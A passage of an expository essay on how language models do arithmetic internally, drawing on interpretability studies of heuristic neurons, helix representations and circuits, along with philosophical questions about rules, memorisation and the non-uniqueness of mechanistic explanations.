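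The circuit needs only about 200 neurons (individual units) in each of the later MLP layers, or 1.5 per cent, to achieve high faithfulness. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

### How 158 wins

A neuron's input weights determine when it is active, and its output weights determine which tokens' scores it raises. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of the important neurons for every pair of numbers and found recognisable patterns of several types:

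| Type | Example of when a neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The result is a multiple of 8 |
| Digit pattern | The result has a 6 in the tens place |
| Equal numbers | The two numbers are the same (in subtraction, the neuron raises 0) |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance by activating when the first is even. These often pass information to later neurons instead of directly raising the probability of the answer.

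A simplified example with three neurons shows how such patterns can single out the answer to "226 − 68 =". Suppose one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer, gets all three points.

| Answer | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
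|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 458 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 160 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No single neuron picks out 158, but it is the only number below 1,000 that all three boost. Another 44 numbers get a boost from two of the neurons, so a little noise could put one of those numbers ahead of 158. The real circuit has many more neurons to separate 158 from the others.

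### Evidence from ablation and training

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into these types. Their test was fairly lenient. If 1,000 questions fitted a pattern, a neuron counted as following it when at least 600 of the 1,000 questions that activated the neuron most fitted the pattern. With many patterns to try, the 91 per cent figure shows that most of these neurons have a recognisable tendency, but not that they follow it exactly. The researchers acknowledge that people chose the patterns and that the models may use different categories.

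Ablation shows that the patterns affect the model's accuracy. When the researchers disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on questions that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other questions generally fell less. They then took one question at a time and disabled neurons from all the patterns it fitted. This reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons from patterns it didn't fit.

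Questions that Llama3-8B got wrong fitted the patterns of slightly more neurons than questions it got right, but together those neurons promoted the right answer less. The models' mistakes were therefore not due to a shortage of relevant neurons. Some neurons fail to respond to cases that fit their pattern, and others respond but promote the right answer too weakly.

Pythia-6.9B's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so the researchers could also watch the mechanism develop. The neurons took on their final patterns gradually. From the earliest stage at which the model was any good at arithmetic, the same kind of ablation ruined its performance at every stage. The researchers found no sign that the patterns had replaced an earlier method, whereas the modular addition network memorised its training pairs before it learned to add.

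Nikankin and colleagues describe what the models have learned as "a combination of many memorized rules", which they place between an algorithm and memorisation. This might explain why the edit meant to remove memorised text also damaged arithmetic, since a model probably uses a conditional about results between 150 and 180 on very few passages.

### Size and last digit in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs from 30 million features, units that each tend to be active for one recognisable thing. They traced which features affected which, then tested their conclusions on the original model.

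They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum's approximate size, and leads from a number near 36 and a number near 60 to a sum near 92. The other determines the last digit, and leads from a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a sum ending in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is closest to 92.

The step from 6 and 9 to 5 works like an entry in a table. Lindsey and colleagues say the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. But it also uses the entry in contexts that don't look like sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature for 6 and 9 was active where a measurement had begun at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number was probably 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995, because adding 36 to 1959 gives the year. When the researchers replaced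 this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

The result of such a step can be an intermediate value. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but the rest of the expression activates other features that use the 9 to calculate 27.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They examined how it produced 95 in the same conversation and found the two paths again, with no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do sums separately. A model's statement of a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule produced its answers, which supports the doubt about models that can state a function after seeing only its values. However, the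 mismatch concerns answers given all at once. A model that writes out each step of a procedure may depend on what it has written, as models trained to recite a program for addition did.

Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the substitute model captures the original imperfectly.

### Numbers on a helix

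Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to a single algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They first showed that much of the models' activity for a number a can be reconstructed from nine values: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the four periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this representation a generalised helix, because a circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

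On the circle with period 10, each step is a tenth of a turn, so a number's position gives its last digit. The number 36 is at six tenths and 59 is at nine tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the sum is at 95 hundredths of a turn. Its neighbours 94 and 96 are in almost the same place on that circle but are well separated on the circle with period 10. The modular addition network's circles also work this way, with some separating numbers that others place close together.

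To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed one number in a sum and then restored the activity for the original number. Restoring all of that activity raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. Restoring only the part that fitted the helix raised it by up to 7.21, and restoring a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by up to 6.13.

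In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this as the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices, the step where the clock and pizza methods differ. They also say the clock may be one of several methods a model uses together. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

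### Waves read by neurons

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into algorithmic and heuristic camps, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. But the two camps may be describing some of the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that most strongly promotes 164, 163, 464, 363 and 63. They classify it as responding to a digit pattern, a 6 in the tens place, but a wave with a period of 100 and a peak near 63 would favour the same numbers. Another neuron responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as a wave with a period of 5 would. Claude's two paths also fit this wave description, since short periods give the last digit, while the longest period and the straight line give the approximate size.

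The match is incomplete. The neuron that favours multiples of 8 has a pattern with a period of 8, which the helix lacks. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the helix did worse than the statistical summary on multiplying by 1.5 and on whole-number division.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to joining the accounts. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to make 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six places round it. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction made it answer a sum with 14, or sometimes 114. Even when the model gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October,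 it had often computed the right total internally.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP neurons. These fall into separate clusters, each computing the sum for one period, and the model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The patterns that had looked unrelated therefore have a simple organisation, at least in this layer.

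Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested three Llama 3 models on arithmetic problems written in symbols, in words and as computer code. Llama-3-8B multiplied correctly 97 per cent of the time in code, but only 75 per cent in symbols and 65 per cent in words. But much the same neurons were important in all three formats. When the model failed in one format and succeeded in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one corrected over 97 per cent of addition and subtraction errors.

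This shows that the neurons carry the answer in every format, but it is weaker evidence that they calculate the answer, because activity copied from late layers may already contain it. The neurons' patterns also varied more between formats than their importance did. On average, only 31 per cent of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B fell into exactly the same types in all three formats, although the types usually overlapped. A label such as "responds to results between 150 and 180" may therefore describe a neuron accurately in one format and less well in another.

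Both 2026 studies used models that Meta released in 2024, so their results may not hold for the newest models. Models that split numbers into single digits would also need a different method.

### Small rules, summaries or licences

The neuron for results from 150 to 180 could arguably be called a small stored rule, since one mechanism handles alike the 4,216 subtractions of numbers up to 300 that have results in that range. But a stored rule, as defined here, produces the answer to each case it covers, and this neuron only favours 31 possible answers. Neurons like it also miss some cases that fit their patterns, as soft laws have exceptions. The rule reading would be stronger if a better description of the pattern, perhaps as a wave, made the exceptions disappear, and weaker if the neuron mainly missed sums that were rare in training.

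The neuron could also be a summary of past cases. The model must have learned the pattern from particular sums, and the word "memorised" suggests that it kept them in some form. However, a stored observation is a trace of a particular case, and the feature for 6 and 9 doesn't seem to belong to any one sum, since it works for minutes and journal volumes as well as for 36 + 59. Researchers could test the summary reading by removing a few sums from the training text and retraining the model. If the neuron then stopped responding to those sums and their close neighbours but otherwise behaved as before, it would look like a collection of traces. The holes that appeared when researchers withheld a block of sums are suggestive, but they were in the answers of whole models, not the responses of single neurons.

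The licence reading fits the neuron's conditional form. The neuron contains no statement of a law of subtraction, and Claude's mistaken account of its method shows that a model may be unable to report such steps. The evidence on the other marks is mixed. If each operation had its own licences, we might expect separate neurons for addition and subtraction, but the model uses many neurons for both. The neurons are specific to numbers, but the model also uses them for months after converting the months to numbers.

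The main difficulty is that a licence takes its holder to a conclusion, but no single neuron takes the model from 226 − 68 to 158. Ramsey's chances fit neurons better, since they are rules for expecting something with a certain probability. But several chances that bear on one case don't determine how to combine them, whereas the model adds up its neurons' contributions to each answer's score. Every extra point multiplies an answer's odds against its rivals by about 2.7, so in the simplified example 158 would be about 2.7 times as likely as 168. We can still say the whole model is ready to go from the question to 158, but this leaves out how it gets there. On the stricter reading, which requires entitlement, a neuron isn't the kind of thing that could hold a licence.

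### A fourth description

These difficulties suggest a fourth description, in which a learned generalisation consists of many narrow conditionals whose effects add up. No single conditional gives the answer, expresses the general law or records a particular case. Disabling a rule should ruin every answer it covers, and deleting a stored entry should ruin only one, but disabling one kind of narrow conditional should weaken many answers and make some of them wrong. Nikankin and colleagues found this last pattern.

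We count the waves in the modular addition network as one mechanism rather than many narrow conditionals, even though each wave also favours many answers, because a short formula reproduces nearly all the network's scores. Nobody has found such a formula for arithmetic in a language model. Researchers might still find one, just as networks that multiply looked disorderly until someone arranged the numbers by exponent. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B already make the fourth description less convincing for small sums than it was in 2024. It is more convincing for multiplication and division, where the helix explains less.

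Replacing the neurons' activity with a formula can show whether the irregularities in that activity matter. In the modular addition network, the irregularities were mostly noise around a rule. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity entering GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept only about 75 per cent of its performance with the real activity. Either their formula was incomplete, or the irregular parts contributed to the arithmetic.

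## Why one network can fit several descriptions

Some neurons that language models use for arithmetic fit two descriptions, a digit pattern and a wave, and researchers may be able to decide between them with further experiments. But two descriptions can also agree on every answer a network will ever give, even if the network has only one weight.

### One line, two formulas

Suppose a model answers wx to any input x, and learns from two cases: the input 1 with the answer 2, and the input 2 with the answer 4. The best value for w is 2, so the model has learned to double its input. But we can also write its answer as a weighted sum over the two cases:

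f(x) = 0.4 × (1 × x) + 0.8 × (2 × x)

The products in brackets measure how similar x is to each training input, as in a kernel machine. For an input of 3, the sum is 1.2 + 4.8 = 6, which is also twice 3. The two formulas give the same output for every input, so no set of outputs could be evidence for one over the other.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give a similar example from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict a planet's orbit can use either, just as someone who only wants the answers can use either of the two formulas for the line.

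It matters more when we ask what a device stores. A device that doubles its input keeps one number. A device that calculates the sum keeps an entry for each case, and with a million training cases it would need a million entries. If we delete the entry for the input 1, the second device answers 4.8 to an input of 3. The doubling device has no such entry to delete. (If we retrain either device on the remaining case alone, it will answer 6 again, because that case lies on the same line.)

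Suppose the answer in the second case had been 5 instead of 4. The best weight would then be 2.4, and removing that case should bring it back to 2. Someone who has kept both cases can drop the second and fit the line again, but someone who has kept only 2.4 can't work out the new weight, because many other sets of cases would also have given 2.4.

Editing is less informative here. Raising 0.8 to 0.9 changes the slope from 2 to 2.2, which changes the answer to every input except 0, just as changing the single weight would. To show that a device stores cases, researchers would need to find a separate part for each case and remove the parts one at a time. The model with one weight has no such parts. The sum is still a true account of training, like the kernel formula for larger networks, because gradient descent starting from zero builds the weight from exactly these contributions.

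### Plus and quus

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) presents Kripke's sceptical argument, which concerns rules that agree on all the answers so far but not on all possible ones. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and you answer 125 when somebody asks you for 68 + 57. A sceptic replies that nothing in your past use of "plus" makes 125 a better answer than 5. Perhaps you have always meant "quus", which agrees with addition if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so every sum you have done fits both rules.

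The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125 but asks what makes it true that you meant addition. Saying that you learned to add by counting two heaps together doesn't answer this, because "count" might also have meant something that agrees with counting only for small heaps. *Machines of Meaning* quotes Wittgenstein on the underlying paradox, that "every course of action can be made to accord with the rule".

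A network that has answered correctly on every sum of numbers below 57 could be computing addition or a function that differs from it from 57 upwards. Engineers can read every weight in the network, which they can't do with a person. They can also run it on 68 and 57, and look for a mechanism that treats numbers in the higher range differently. For the network that adds modulo 113, they can test every pair, so there is no untested case where a rival rule could differ.

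This is a version of the dispositional reply to Kripke, according to which to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, their dispositions perfectly fit a function other than addition, so the reply implies that they mean that function and never make a mistake. People's dispositions also don't cover every sum, because some numbers are too long to add in a lifetime. We already have to know that people mean addition before we can decide that what matters is how they would answer if they lived long enough and never slipped.

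Both objections apply to networks, however much we know about their weights. Barman and colleagues report that language models added almost perfectly at the lengths they were trained on, but that their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range but didn't remove the collapse. We can describe such a model as adding but making mistakes with long numbers, or as perfectly computing a function that agrees with addition only up to a certain length.

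Barman and colleagues treat the collapse as a prediction of the plus/quus problem, which seems too strong. Kripke's argument applies just as well to a person or a model that has added correctly at every length so far, so a failure doesn't support it. The collapse is ordinary evidence that the model lacks a mechanism that works at every length, or has one that doesn't receive the right inputs.

The problem of errors also affects claims about what a network represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine a network that judges correctly whether two things are the same, except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. An algorithm with that exception written into it describes the network more accurately than one without it. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why we might still prefer to say that the network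 follows the simpler algorithm and has made a mistake. A larger system that contains the network may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it, or the simpler algorithm may better predict what the network will do next.

The weights could provide another reason. Suppose a network fails on long numbers because its signals for position run out, and engineers correct its answers by supplying new signals, without changing the part that adds. It would then be natural to call the failures errors. The sceptic can still ask why the repaired network should set the standard, but that question is about what the network ought to answer, like the question of whether it is entitled to its inferences. Kripke's own solution was that a community's practice of correction determines which answers are right. As Barman and colleagues point out, such a practice doesn't explain what capacity produces the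 answers. With access to every weight, we can therefore find out which function a network computes on the inputs it can take, but we can't settle Kripke's question about correctness.

### Eighty-five circuits for XOR

Even when researchers know exactly which function a network computes, they may find several explanations of how it does so. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the XOR of two bits. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR.

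A simplified example shows how one unit can be two different gates. Suppose a unit's activity is the number of inputs that are 1:

| Inputs | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The unit is an OR gate if we count activity above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we raise the threshold to 1.5.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that responded to interventions as the algorithms' intermediate steps should. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to its units. As they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less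 spare capacity.

These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. The unit in the table counts its inputs. That description covers both the OR reading and the AND reading, which seem to conflict only because we allowed the unit just two values. Other circuits may differ only in parts that do nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that adding a variable with no effect on the output leaves a circuit just as faithful to the network. XOR of two bits also has only four cases, so a rule that covers them differs little from a table that lists them. But some of the explanations Méloux and colleagues found do involve different intermediate steps, and all of these scored perfectly on their tests.

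### Different circuits in language models

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. This is partly because there are so many possible circuits. A set of 40 connections contains about 138 billion different subsets of 20, and many of these will add up to nearly the same output. Small differences in the output won't change the model's answer if the right answer scores far enough above the alternatives.

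*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are more common when a model is unsure than when it is confident, although the earlier result might suggest the opposite. The two results need not conflict, since the experiments tested only subsets of one small group of neurons at a time.

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to answer D. They used common tokens in some versions and rare ones in others, and extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections, which made it look as if the models copied rare tokens by a special method.

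But connections from the circuit for one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of a circuit's performance. The researchers could also swap internal activity between runs on common and rare tokens. They concluded that their search had found different samples of one mechanism.

The same tests can also detect two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers in which one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "ignore the prompt and give the memorised partner of this token". In six of these models, ablation first confirmed that the two tasks relied on different groups of components. The tests then found that the circuits differed, and so did what the circuits did. So researchers can still tell a general copying procedure from a set of memorised pairs,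 at least in small models, even though several descriptions can fit one network. In the larger models, the tests could have missed very small differences, or differences between positions in the text.

### When the mapping does the work

Many claims that a network implements an algorithm rely on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network. For example, a network might judge whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this task checks the first pair, checks the second and compares the results. To test whether the network implements this algorithm, researchers run it on two matching pairs, for which the right answer is yes. They then replace the activity that supposedly records the first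 result with activity from a run in which the first pair didn't match. If the network's answer changes to no, the algorithm has passed one test as a description of the network.

The researchers need a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's steps. The simplest map assigns each step to particular units. A linear map can first rotate the list of activities, so one step may involve many units. A non-linear map can transform the list in more complicated ways.

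Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof requires some fairly mild conditions, the most important being that every layer keeps different inputs distinct. The activity in a layer then identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the result of any step of the algorithm for that input. For example, if a layer merely copied the four shapes, the map itself could compare them.

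Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". They fitted non-linear maps between an algorithm for this task and language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The maps passed every test.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued decades earlier that if any mapping is allowed, almost any physical object implements almost any program. Philosophers responded by requiring the mapping to preserve causal relations as well as sequences of states. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger version of the old argument because it applies even with that requirement. A lookup table and a rule for adding could both fit the same addition network in this sense, so we could not infer from the fit of either one that the network uses it.

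The proof no longer works if only linear maps are allowed. Linear maps also gave more sensible results in the experiment with names, coming close to a perfect fit only once the model had learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store sequences in a way no linear map captures, though they knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model, so the restriction may be safe there in practice.

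Choosing the simplest description is of limited help. Méloux and colleagues question whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. Simplicity is more useful for checking the map between the algorithm and the network, because a map that has to be complex enough to solve the task by itself is poor evidence about the network. The same is true of probes. Sutter and colleagues could fit the algorithm to the network with increasingly simple maps as training went on.

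The most convincing remedy is to fit a description using one kind of input or intervention and test its predictions on another. Sutter and colleagues' maps failed on names that hadn't been used to fit them. A map that captured the model's own way of keeping track of names should have worked for new ones. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm, the child should also be able to compare arrows pointing up or down.

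Researchers can't use prediction to choose between descriptions that agree about every experiment they are able to do. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) state this limit mathematically in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. Let D be the average information per trial for distinguishing the real mechanism from the nearest one that would make a claim false. If D is 0, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, establishing it with an error rate of α takes at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average, which is about 300 when α is 5 per cent and D is 0.01.

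Their clearest example is a pair of four-unit networks, one with loops and the other a simple chain. At a certain delay, both give the same outputs for the same inputs, so observing only inputs and outputs at that delay can't tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit can, with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The researchers also established 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. An example is the claim that some pair of attention heads is enough for a task, which can be true even if several pairs would do.

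### Levels and common causes

Some descriptions of a network seem to conflict but apply at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. "It adds modulo 113", "it combines waves" and a list of weights describe the same network at these three levels, and all three can be true. Pluralists apply the same idea to descriptions that explain different things. For example, the sum over training cases explains how the weights developed, so it need not conflict with a stored rule. An inference licence need not conflict with a stored rule either.

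Under pluralism, a network that only multiplies and adds numbers can still have a rule. The addition network does, because its multiplications and additions carry out the rule. Arguing that a network can't have a rule because it only multiplies and adds is an example of a common mistake, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* calls the Redescription Fallacy.

But pluralism can't settle disputes within one level. The clock and the pizza are both procedures for adding, and a network with one entry for the name "a" differs from one with ten entries for the sentences containing it. Méloux and colleagues held the level fixed when they counted conflicting explanations, so that nobody could reconcile the explanations by assigning them to different levels.

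A realist holds that Evans's common-cause test can still decide many of these disputes. It distinguishes one entry from ten, and a device that doubles from a device that adds up contributions from stored cases. The results of Makou and colleagues support this view, since different circuits were parts of one mechanism, while copying and remembered pairs were not. The test can't distinguish the clock from the pizza, because either would be a common cause of all the answers. To tell them apart, researchers need interventions that would give different results under the two methods. The test also can't decide whether a network that fails on long numbers is adding badly or computing another function well.

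The size of a circuit's parts is a problem for the realist. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are consistent for a given task but much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but inconsistent. If the parts are as large as an MLP, almost any two of a network's answers have a common cause, even if the network memorised them separately.

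The realist can reply that a shared part must also pass the editing test, which requires that changing the part changes the related answers to match and leaves the others alone. Researchers can look for such a part among single neurons, groups of neurons or directions in a layer's activity. They choose where to look and which answers count as related, but whether the part exists then depends on the network.
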